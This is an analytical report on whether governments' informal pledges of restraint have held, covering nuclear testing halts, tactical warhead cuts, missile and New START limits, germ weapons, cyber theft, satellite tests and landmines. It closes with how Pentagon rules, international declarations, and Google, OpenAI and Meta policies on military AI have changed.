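In 1974 France promised to end atmospheric tests, and the International Court of Justice treated that promise as legally binding. France later promised to stop testing altogether, but openly revised that promise in June 1995, when President Jacques Chirac announced up to eight underground tests in the South Pacific. The first test came nearly three months later, which gave governments time to protest and shoppers time to boycott French wine, and France stopped after six. This notice was much more useful than the notice given in 1961, though it didn't prevent the tests.

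Governments expected a treaty to replace these halts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions but cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), 188 states have signed, but nine of the 44, including the United States, have not ratified. The halts therefore still depend largely on each government's word. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) recounts that President Vladimir Putin signed a law in November 2023 withdrawing Russia's ratification. Russia said it was only matching the American position and would not test first.

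The United States has had the least reason to break the moratorium on nuclear testing. It conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, and its laboratories now check warheads with supercomputers and with experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. China had conducted only 45 tests when it stopped. It is now enlarging its arsenal and would probably learn much more from new tests than the United States would.

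On October 30, 2025, President Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, but his energy secretary said within days that the planned tests would not involve any nuclear explosions. Putin told officials to draft proposals on whether Russia should prepare to test. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, as Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

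In early 2026 the United States made a more specific charge, that China had carried out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. The alleged yield was 10 tons of TNT, about 1/1,500 that of the Hiroshima bomb. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, says data from the treaty's monitoring network and from civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. An explosion that small can look like a chemical blast or a minor earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but neither the United States nor China has ratified it. A 2019 American assessment that Russia had carried out small secret tests is also contested.

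American and Chinese officials quietly discussed the 2020 event during 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), the two sides had reportedly considered visits to each other's nuclear sites, but Chinese officials denied proposing any. In May, France, Britain and the United States suggested talks on detecting tests of any size. In October, the American mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", which made such talks less likely.

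By early December 2026 none of the five had openly resumed nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and France have kept their pledges since 1996, but they have had no strong motive to break them. Russia and China have held no test large enough for outsiders to identify with confidence, and the public evidence is not enough to determine whether they have held smaller ones. The US government may have better intelligence behind its accusation of small tests than it has published, but it also has an interest in making that accusation if it wants to test again.

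### The warheads that Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin gave up

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, unlike the strategic weapons that the superpowers aim at each other's homelands. In 1991 no treaty specifically limited tactical warheads, and the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 of them by one unofficial estimate. That August, hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Soviet republics were breaking away, some with nuclear weapons on their soil, and an armed movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some of these weapons.

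On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical warheads, which comprised about 2,150 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also take all tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Gorbachev made largely matching promises eight days later. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, repeated Gorbachev's promises and added a deeper cut in air-launched weapons.

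These statements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Treaties and Agreements* lists them as "reciprocal unilateral commitments" that are neither legally binding nor verifiable. Verification would have taken time that Bush did not think he had. It would also have required counting warheads in storage, which no arms treaty had done, since treaties counted missiles, bombers and launchers. Gorbachev proposed a binding treaty with inspections, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

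Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, estimate that the initiatives removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons from the US and Soviet arsenals, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. Most of these weapons were later dismantled. The figure depends on unofficial estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991, because neither side declared how many weapons it had at the start.

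The United States finished its pledged cuts in 2003, five years late, mainly because it had limited capacity to dismantle warheads. The pledge counts as kept, but it wasn't tested, because the United States gave up little that it wanted. The Joint Chiefs had proposed going further and destroying every tactical nuclear weapon at sea, but civilians at the Pentagon insisted on storing some cruise missile warheads, which the United States retired after 2010.

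Russia's record is less clear. It had planned to finish its cuts by 2000, and in spring 2004 its diplomats said it had cut Soviet tactical weapons by 75% and was almost done. Six months later the government said it no longer considered itself bound and called the initiatives a gesture of "goodwill". In 2007 a Russian general said the last ground-launched warheads were gone and the initiatives had required a cut of only 64%. Sokov and Potter think Russia probably did finish, two or three years after it said it was no longer bound. In 2018 the Foreign Ministry said the initiatives remained "fully relevant".

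Part of the dispute comes from the term "central storage", where both sides had promised to move some weapons. The Americans took it to mean depots far from the ships and aircraft that could carry them. The Russians took it to mean any depot run by the Defense Ministry's nuclear custodians, and some of those are at naval bases. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, still note that some Russian storage sites may be close to operational forces. Storing a warhead a short drive from its ship is a much smaller concession than storing it hundreds of miles away, but Russia can truthfully describe both as central storage.

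Nobody outside Russia can check the 75% either without knowing the starting number. NATO and Russia began exchanging percentages in 1997 but stopped in 1999 over the war in Kosovo. Some evidence also suggests that Russia did not fully comply. In 2023 Putin said that Russia had supplied Belarus with Iskander missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, although Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to destroy all warheads for missiles of this type. Russia may have built new ones after 2004, when it no longer felt bound, or may never have destroyed them all. Nobody doubts that the Russian cuts were enormous, but it is impossible to determine whether Russia kept the whole pledge.

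### Russia's missile moratorium

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States withdrew in August 2019, after five years of accusing Russia of violating it with the 9M729 cruise missile. Putin then promised not to deploy missiles of this range in any region until American ones appeared there, and invited the United States to do the same.

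The United States and its allies rejected Russia's offer almost at once. They objected that Russia had already deployed the missiles it was promising not to deploy, according to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025). American officials had told allies in 2019 that four battalions of 9M729 missiles were in service. Russia maintained that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometers. In 2020 Putin offered to let inspectors confirm that there were none in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic, if Russia could inspect American missile defense sites in Poland and Romania. The inspections never took place, and they would not have covered the rest of Russia.

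Russia also had some grounds for complaint. In April 2024 the US Army took its Typhon launcher, which can fire the medium-range Tomahawk cruise missile, to the Philippines for exercises. It later sent Typhon to Australia, and the US and German governments agreed on a deployment in Germany.

On August 4, 2025, Russia's Foreign Ministry declared the moratorium over. In a statement quoted by the Kyiv Independent, it said events were "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and Asia. Russia had promised to observe the moratorium in each region until American missiles were in place there. They had arguably reached Asia, but in Europe the Americans had only held an exercise with a related launcher and announced a plan. Russia therefore dropped the European part of its promise before its own condition had been met.

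Russia had also stopped keeping the promise. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and by the time it ended the moratorium it was mass-producing the missile and preparing to station it in Belarus. Debris from strikes in early 2026 showed that Russia was also using the 9M729 against Ukraine. Kristensen and colleagues think this supports reports that it first did so in 2022.

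If the American assessment of the 9M729 is right, as the evidence suggests, Russia was secretly breaking this pledge from the day Putin made it. In 2025 Russia openly ended the pledge, which had restrained very little. The offer still helped Putin by making the United States look like the side that wanted new missiles in Europe.

### Keeping New START's limits without the treaty

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data. According to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* of the treaty, Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits, and the United States said it would too.

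In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department concluded in January 2025 that Russia had not gone far over the limit during 2024 but "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. The department could not certify that Russia had complied.

Independent analysts can't settle the question either. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia remains below the limits, yet they estimate that it has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. That makes 1,596 before counting any bombers, which is above the limit of 1,550. They work from satellite photographs and old treaty data, and their margin of error is much larger than the excess. Their method would probably reveal a buildup of several hundred warheads but not one of several dozen.

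New START was due to expire on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep its limits for one more year, provided that "the United States acts in a similar spirit" and does not upset the existing balance (quoted by the arms control group Deep Cuts). Trump called this a "good idea". Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally replied. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but after New START expired, Trump said he wanted a better treaty. American officials objected that New START left out Russia's tactical weapons and all of China's weapons.

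Six days after the treaty ended, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The United States had made no such promise. Both countries could add warheads fairly quickly because many of their missiles carry fewer than they can hold. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%. Arming bombers would take hours or days and loading submarines would take months, but refitting all the land-based missiles could take years.

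In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, complained that Washington had ignored the offer and was ready to bring stored warheads back into service. He acknowledged that it had not announced any increase, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). Some Americans want an increase, including Balzer (2026), who argues in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the administration "would be right to upload warheads". But in its August strategy review, the Pentagon planned to put less weight on destroying enemy nuclear forces before they can strike, which suggests less need for an increase because that mission requires a great many warheads, as the Arms Control Association noted.

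Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits on arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On December 5 Lavrov said that going back to the old agreements would hardly be useful. He argued that Russia now had to take British and French warheads into account, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026).

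No large Russian buildup has come to light, so Russia seems to have kept the main part of its pledge for now. The pledge hasn't been tested, because Russia can't add many warheads quickly and doing so would give the United States a reason to add its own. No one can determine whether Russia is under the limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Putin's offer expires in February 2027.

### Reciprocity, military need and detection

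Low military need best explains which of these pledges held. The American armed forces were glad to be rid of most of their tactical weapons in 1991, and after a few years without testing, American laboratories had other ways to check warheads. The Soviet Union wanted new bombs in 1961, and Russia wanted the 9M729 missile, and both went ahead. This is what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. The 1958 halt is a partial exception, since it lasted almost three years even though weapons designers on both sides badly wanted to test.

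Reciprocity helped start both the nuclear testing halt and the cuts of 1991. It also meant that when one side resumed testing, as in September 1961, the other was quickly released from its own restraint. Reciprocity works best when the two sides agree that no other country matters to the bargain. Moscow cited French tests in 1961 and now cites French and British warheads, while Washington cites China's buildup. France, Britain and China acted for their own reasons, and none had promised Moscow or Washington anything.

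Easy detection did not always prevent breaches. Khrushchev ordered the Soviet tests of 1961 although they were impossible to miss, because he expected to gain more from testing first than he would lose when the Americans followed. A visible breach does at least settle whether a promise still holds. When detection is poor, governments can disagree for decades about whether a promise has been kept, as they have over Russia's depots, and a false accusation can damage a moratorium as much as a real violation.

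## What became of state pledges on germ weapons, cyber theft, satellite tests and landmines?

States have promised restraint on nuclear tests, germ weapons, cyber theft and anti-satellite missile tests. How easily others could see a breach affected what became of each promise, though it was rarely the only influence. Seismometers can detect all but the smallest nuclear tests, and several countries can track the debris when a missile destroys a satellite. But a hacker who copies a company's designs may go unnoticed for years, and no instrument can tell from a distance whether a vaccine plant is also making germ weapons.

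### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would limit its biological research to defense, such as vaccines. He also told the Pentagon to plan how to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the promise to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. No treaty required any of this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of such weapons, and the United States had not yet ratified it.

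Secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a large scale. But victims take days to fall ill, and wind and sunlight can ruin an attack, so commanders could not plan a battle around the weapons. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive research, but the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to end it.

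Nixon told the public that biological weapons might cause global epidemics. A book review, Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, calls this a red herring, because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. The reviewer finds it more plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", which would have reduced the advantage the United States got from its nuclear arsenal. Ed Regis, who wrote the book under review, suspects that a 1968 accident also mattered, when a test at the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed 3,000 sheep. The reviewer correctly objects that the test involved nerve gas, but many Americans disliked chemical and biological weapons equally, so the accident may still have mattered.

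Between 1971 and 1973 the United States destroyed its stocks of germ weapons, mostly at an arsenal in Arkansas. Part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the center of the weapons program, became a cancer research laboratory. A later president who wanted the weapons back would have had to rebuild the program, and none has openly tried.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) didn't fully obey the order. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that the agency still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and a few milligrams of cobra venom. A CIA chemist testified that he had decided himself to keep the toxin. The breach was secret but small, and Nixon had not ordered it. The pledge as a whole still counts as kept, but it was not tested, because the United States had little reason to want the weapons.

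### The Soviet program and the Biological Weapons Convention

Nixon's decision cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The convention is legally binding but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this partly because they thought a cheater would gain little of military value.

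The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its existing germ weapons program. It set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. At its height, the program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet germ weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Detection therefore took about 14 years from the Biological Weapons Convention's entry into force in 1975, long enough for almost any government that wanted the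 weapons to benefit from cheating.

This doesn't show that informal promises work better than treaties, because the Soviet leaders wanted germ weapons and the Americans mostly didn't. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. The United States was also a more open country, where a Senate committee could expose a few grams of toxin within six years. But the Soviet case shows that a binding treaty did not secure compliance where nobody could inspect.

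Negotiators spent years drafting a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the decisions that led some to question the American commitment to arms control.

### The Obama–Xi agreement on commercial hacking

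On September 25, 2015, President Barack Obama and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. Both remained free to spy for national security. The pledge would not have covered a breach the US government had discovered earlier that year, in which hackers whom officials linked to China took the personnel records of more than 21 million people.

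Whether a theft broke the agreement therefore depended on its purpose, which is much harder to establish than the theft itself. If Chinese hackers copy the plans of a jet engine, they may be working for the air force, for a state-owned manufacturer, or for both.

Xi made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their work. In late August, a few weeks before Xi's state visit, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks, and the administration did not impose the sanctions.

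The number of break-ins active each month did fall, from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, according to a study the security company FireEye published in June 2016. The study covered 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them on networks in the United States, which FireEye attributed to 72 groups probably based in China.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain most of it. FireEye pointed to other possible causes. The American indictments and public exposure by security companies had embarrassed Beijing. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients.

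China may also have become better at hiding its break-ins. FireEye could count only those it saw, mainly in its customers' networks and in its own investigations. If China moved the work from the army's rather careless hackers to more skilled ones at its civilian intelligence ministry, the count would have fallen even if China was stealing as much as before. FireEye still saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts against seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the agreement.

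In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the theft had continued. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from technology companies on behalf of China's intelligence ministry, in a campaign it said lasted into 2018. China denied the accusations.

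There is a lot of American evidence that China secretly broke the pledge, if that evidence is right. We can't determine whether it first held back for a year or two. In 2018, the United States penalized China with tariffs on its goods, partly because of these findings. By then the threat of tariffs was probably a much weaker deterrent, because the two countries were also fighting over market access and industrial subsidies, and China could not have expected to avoid tariffs just by stopping the hacking.

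### Destructive satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites. The test created more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris, according to the Secure World Foundation, an American group that studies space security. On April 18, 2022, the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct such tests, largely in response to Russia's.

The U.S. pledge covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles, which fly straight at a satellite without first entering orbit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes the State Department calling it "verifiable and attributable by many parties". That seems right, because radars track the launch and the wreckage. Destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds have left more than 6,300 pieces of debris since 1968.

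Canada joined the US pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States. But Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have conducted such tests, have not joined. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the pledge. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

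Russia and China wanted a binding treaty against weapons in space and objected that the American promise let the United States keep missiles it had already tested. The United States had opposed their draft treaty without offering an alternative, which often put it on the defensive at the United Nations, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The promise helped American diplomats by giving them something to propose.

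The pledge on satellite tests has been kept but not really tested, because the United States gave up very little by making it. The Secure World Foundation welcomed it as a policy that "solidifies what has been implicit" since 2008, in a statement carried by SatNews, *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). In 2008 the US Navy shot down a failing American spy satellite, which showed that its missile-defense interceptors could reach one. The United States kept the interceptors and can still practice against missiles or empty points in space. It also has more satellites to lose to debris than anyone else. Most of the other countries that joined the pledge have never had an anti-satellite missile.

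No destructive test of a direct-ascent missile is known to have taken place since Russia's in 2021, even by the three states that rejected the pledge. Those states may be reluctant to endanger their own satellites, or may have learned what they needed from earlier tests. The pledge and the UN vote may also have made another test more politically damaging, but the lack of tests since 2021 is weak evidence of that. Eleven years passed between the United States shooting down a satellite in 2008 and India's test in 2019, when no such pledge existed.

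States can also threaten satellites in ways the promise doesn't cover, including jamming, lasers and satellites that attack other satellites. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. The United States is planning a missile shield called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit, and could build all of it without breaking its promise. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, other countries would see the interceptors as possible anti-satellite weapons, and that could undermine talks on responsible behavior in space.

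### Landmines and changes of government

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person comes near or touches them. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans them all, but the United States never joined, mainly because it wanted to keep the option of using them in Korea. Unlike the convention, US promises distinguish between persistent mines, which can stay dangerous for decades, and non-persistent mines, which are built to destroy or deactivate themselves.

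The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) traces how presidents changed these promises up to the end of 2024. Together with a later change, the record since 2014 looks like this:

| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2014 | Obama | Ends production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. |
| September 23, 2014 | Obama | Rules out their use outside the Korean Peninsula and promises to destroy stocks not needed there. |
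| January 31, 2020 | Trump | Cancels Obama's policy and lets commanders use non-persistent mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances. |
| June 21, 2022 | Biden | Restores Obama's limits and adds a promise not to export or transfer the mines. |
| November 20 and December 2, 2024 | Biden | Announces two transfers of non-persistent mines to Ukraine. |
| December 2, 2025 | Trump | The Pentagon drops Biden's policy and again removes the geographic limits. |

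Obama and Biden both said they wanted the United States to join the convention eventually. In *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2014), the White House promised to work diligently on alternatives that would make this possible, and it promised much the same in a 2022 document with the same title. Republicans in Congress doubted the value of restraint that other countries didn't match. In September 2022, four senior Republican members asked the administration whether its policy would give Russia, China or North Korea any reason to join the convention.

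Trump revised US landmine policy openly in 2020. The defense secretary signed the Department of Defense's new *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), and an official briefed reporters the same day.

Biden's transfers of landmines to Ukraine are harder to classify. His 2022 policy allowed transfers only for mine detection, removal and destruction, but Ukraine wanted the mines to stop Russian infantry. The administration announced the transfers and called them a "limited exception" while keeping the policy in place. The policy contained no such exception, so this was an open breach. The transfers also helped Ukraine break the Ottawa Convention, to which it was a party, and the policy had expressly ruled out such help.

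Until then, the changes in policy had made little difference to what American forces did. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States had not exported or produced new anti-personnel mines for many years, and that its only known use of them since the 1990s was a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. During the war in Ukraine, Washington badly wanted another country to have the mines for the first time in years, and it abandoned its promise.

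The latest change was made much less openly than the one in 2020. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on December 2, 2025, that took effect immediately. The public learned of it 17 days later from a Washington Post story, which the Daily Herald also ran as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Hegseth stated the change plainly in the memo, but he addressed it to military leaders.

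Hegseth reused much of the 2020 memo word for word. But while the 2020 policy had the services continue to dispose of old persistent mines, Hegseth told them to destroy only mines that are unsafe or don't work (Department of War, 2025). He kept the ban on using persistent mines. President George W. Bush's administration had announced in 2004 that the United States would use them only in Korea until 2010 and nowhere after that. Every administration since has kept that promise, probably because the armed forces have self-destructing mines that can do the same job.

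Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early March 2026. That month, photographs from Iran showed what appeared to be American anti-tank mines near Shiraz. US Central Command declined to tell CBS News whether American forces had dropped them. The air-dropped system that scatters these mines can also scatter anti-personnel mines. An expert at the intelligence company Janes saw no anti-personnel mines in the photographs but told reporters that people might not have found them yet, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth in an April letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), which mines the United States had used and what its current policy was.

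Even if American forces did use anti-personnel mines in Iran, they would not have broken a promise about where to use them, because Hegseth had already removed it. *Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, confirms that the United States no longer has a general ban on using them. The US Army is also investing in faster ways to lay mines. In July 2026 it was testing an autonomous version of a dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres, according to *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026).

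The Ottawa Convention has lost members too, although it is binding. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026, all citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Unlike Hegseth, each government had to follow the convention's rules and give six months' notice, during which other members could object and neighbors could prepare. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, and the other members replied that the text does not allow this.

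Hegseth also had a stockpile to draw on. In 2022, eight years after Obama promised to destroy any anti-personnel mines not required for Korea, the United States still held an estimated 3 million, and officials would not say how many of them it needed there. Hegseth needed only a signature to make the mines available again, whereas Nixon's successors would have had to build new weapons and train new people before they could go back on his pledge on germ weapons.

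## Have the limits that states and companies set on military AI held?

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, has lasted since 2012, probably because it forbids so little. The Department of Defense kept the rule, Directive 3000.09, through Trump's first term and updated it in January 2023. OpenAI's Pentagon contract still relied on it in early 2026. American landmine policy, by contrast, has changed with every president since 2014.

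The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also perform reliably under realistic conditions, according to a department summary. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

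The directive has never banned autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research group CSIS before the 2023 update, noted that Pentagon policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Cyber weapons were exempt from the senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that several defensive systems are also exempt, including supervised weapons that intercept sudden attacks on a base.

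The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of human judgment is "appropriate", and that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In practice, the directive slows the approval of new weapons and puts senior officials' names on the decision. The Pentagon discloses little about these reviews, so outsiders can't tell how faithfully it follows the directive. A defense secretary could also rewrite it without asking Congress.

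### Declarations between states

In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding list of good practices. It calls for accountability "within a responsible human chain of command and control" and for efforts to reduce bias and accidents. By that November 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, but China and Russia had not.

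The declaration does not ban any weapon. Its first version included one firm limit, that states should keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States left that sentence out of the version that other states endorsed in November. The United States is not known to have withdrawn its endorsement, but a government can endorse the declaration while changing almost nothing.

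According to the White House, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. This was the first time China had joined the United States in affirming this. The wording is narrower than the sentence dropped in 2023 because it covers the decision but not the information used to make it. Under this wording, either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, and a leader with ten minutes to decide might have little to rely on except the AI's output.

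Neither government is known to have withdrawn the statement. As far as anyone can tell, both have kept to it, but outsiders cannot inspect either country's command systems. The statement also appears untested, since few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

A broader effort, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has lost support. The United States and China both signed a "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The United States signed at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Both declined to sign at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

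The Spanish document had 20 points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed at first, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names, including Britain, France, Ukraine and Pakistan. Russia, India and Israel are also missing. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted more than 60 countries that had endorsed the Seoul document. It doubts there will be a fourth summit.

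*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that some delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made their governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. That may explain some of the missing signatures, but the countries with the most advanced military AI also had the most to give up by signing. The declaration still applies to the countries that signed it, and it calls for procedures that a careful army would want anyway.

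On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a Pentagon AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Under that clause, companies could no longer add limits on military AI beyond those set by the law and the Pentagon's own policies.

### Google, OpenAI and Meta rewrite their rules

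Several companies had already relaxed their limits on military AI. Google made the best-known promise in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company let its Maven contract lapse and said it would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

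That October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It lacked some of the required security certifications as well, so it might have lost the contract anyway. But Google had the ability and the motive to do weapons work, and for some years it turned down at least some of it. The Pentagon still found a supplier. The data company Palantir took on much of Maven and built it into a targeting system that the US military now uses widely.

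It is harder to say whether Google kept the promise to the end. Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government in 2021. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that Google staff had worked to give Israel's military more access to AI tools after the war in Gaza began. The documents behind the story did not establish what the military did with the tools.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed its whole list of things it would not build with AI, including weapons. In a post about the new principles that day, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote about global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They did not mention that the weapons promise was gone. Reporters found out by comparing the old page with the new one.

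OpenAI made a smaller change to its written policy, and an even less visible one. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then replaced it with a version that omitted the phrase, describing the new policy as clearer and more readable. Sam Biddle of the Intercept noticed the deletion and reported it two days later. OpenAI replied that its policy still banned using its tools to harm people or develop weapons, but that some national security work fitted its mission, citing a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency.

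This revision was also quiet. A ban on harm is harder to apply than a ban on military use because it requires a judgment about each project, while anyone can tell whether a customer is an army. By December 2024, OpenAI was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones. It considered this work compatible with its policy because the systems protected troops.

Meta kept the military-use ban in its license for the Llama models, which anyone could download, but made an exception to it. In November 2024 it announced that American defense and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it named Lockheed Martin and Anduril among its partners. It soon extended the exception to close US allies. A few days before the November announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta said the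 researchers had no permission, but it couldn't take back a model they had already downloaded.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 and 2025 | No weapons or technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
| OpenAI, before and after January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Don't "harm yourself or others", for example by using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
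| Meta, before and after November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same ban, with an exception for agencies "working on defense and national security applications" |

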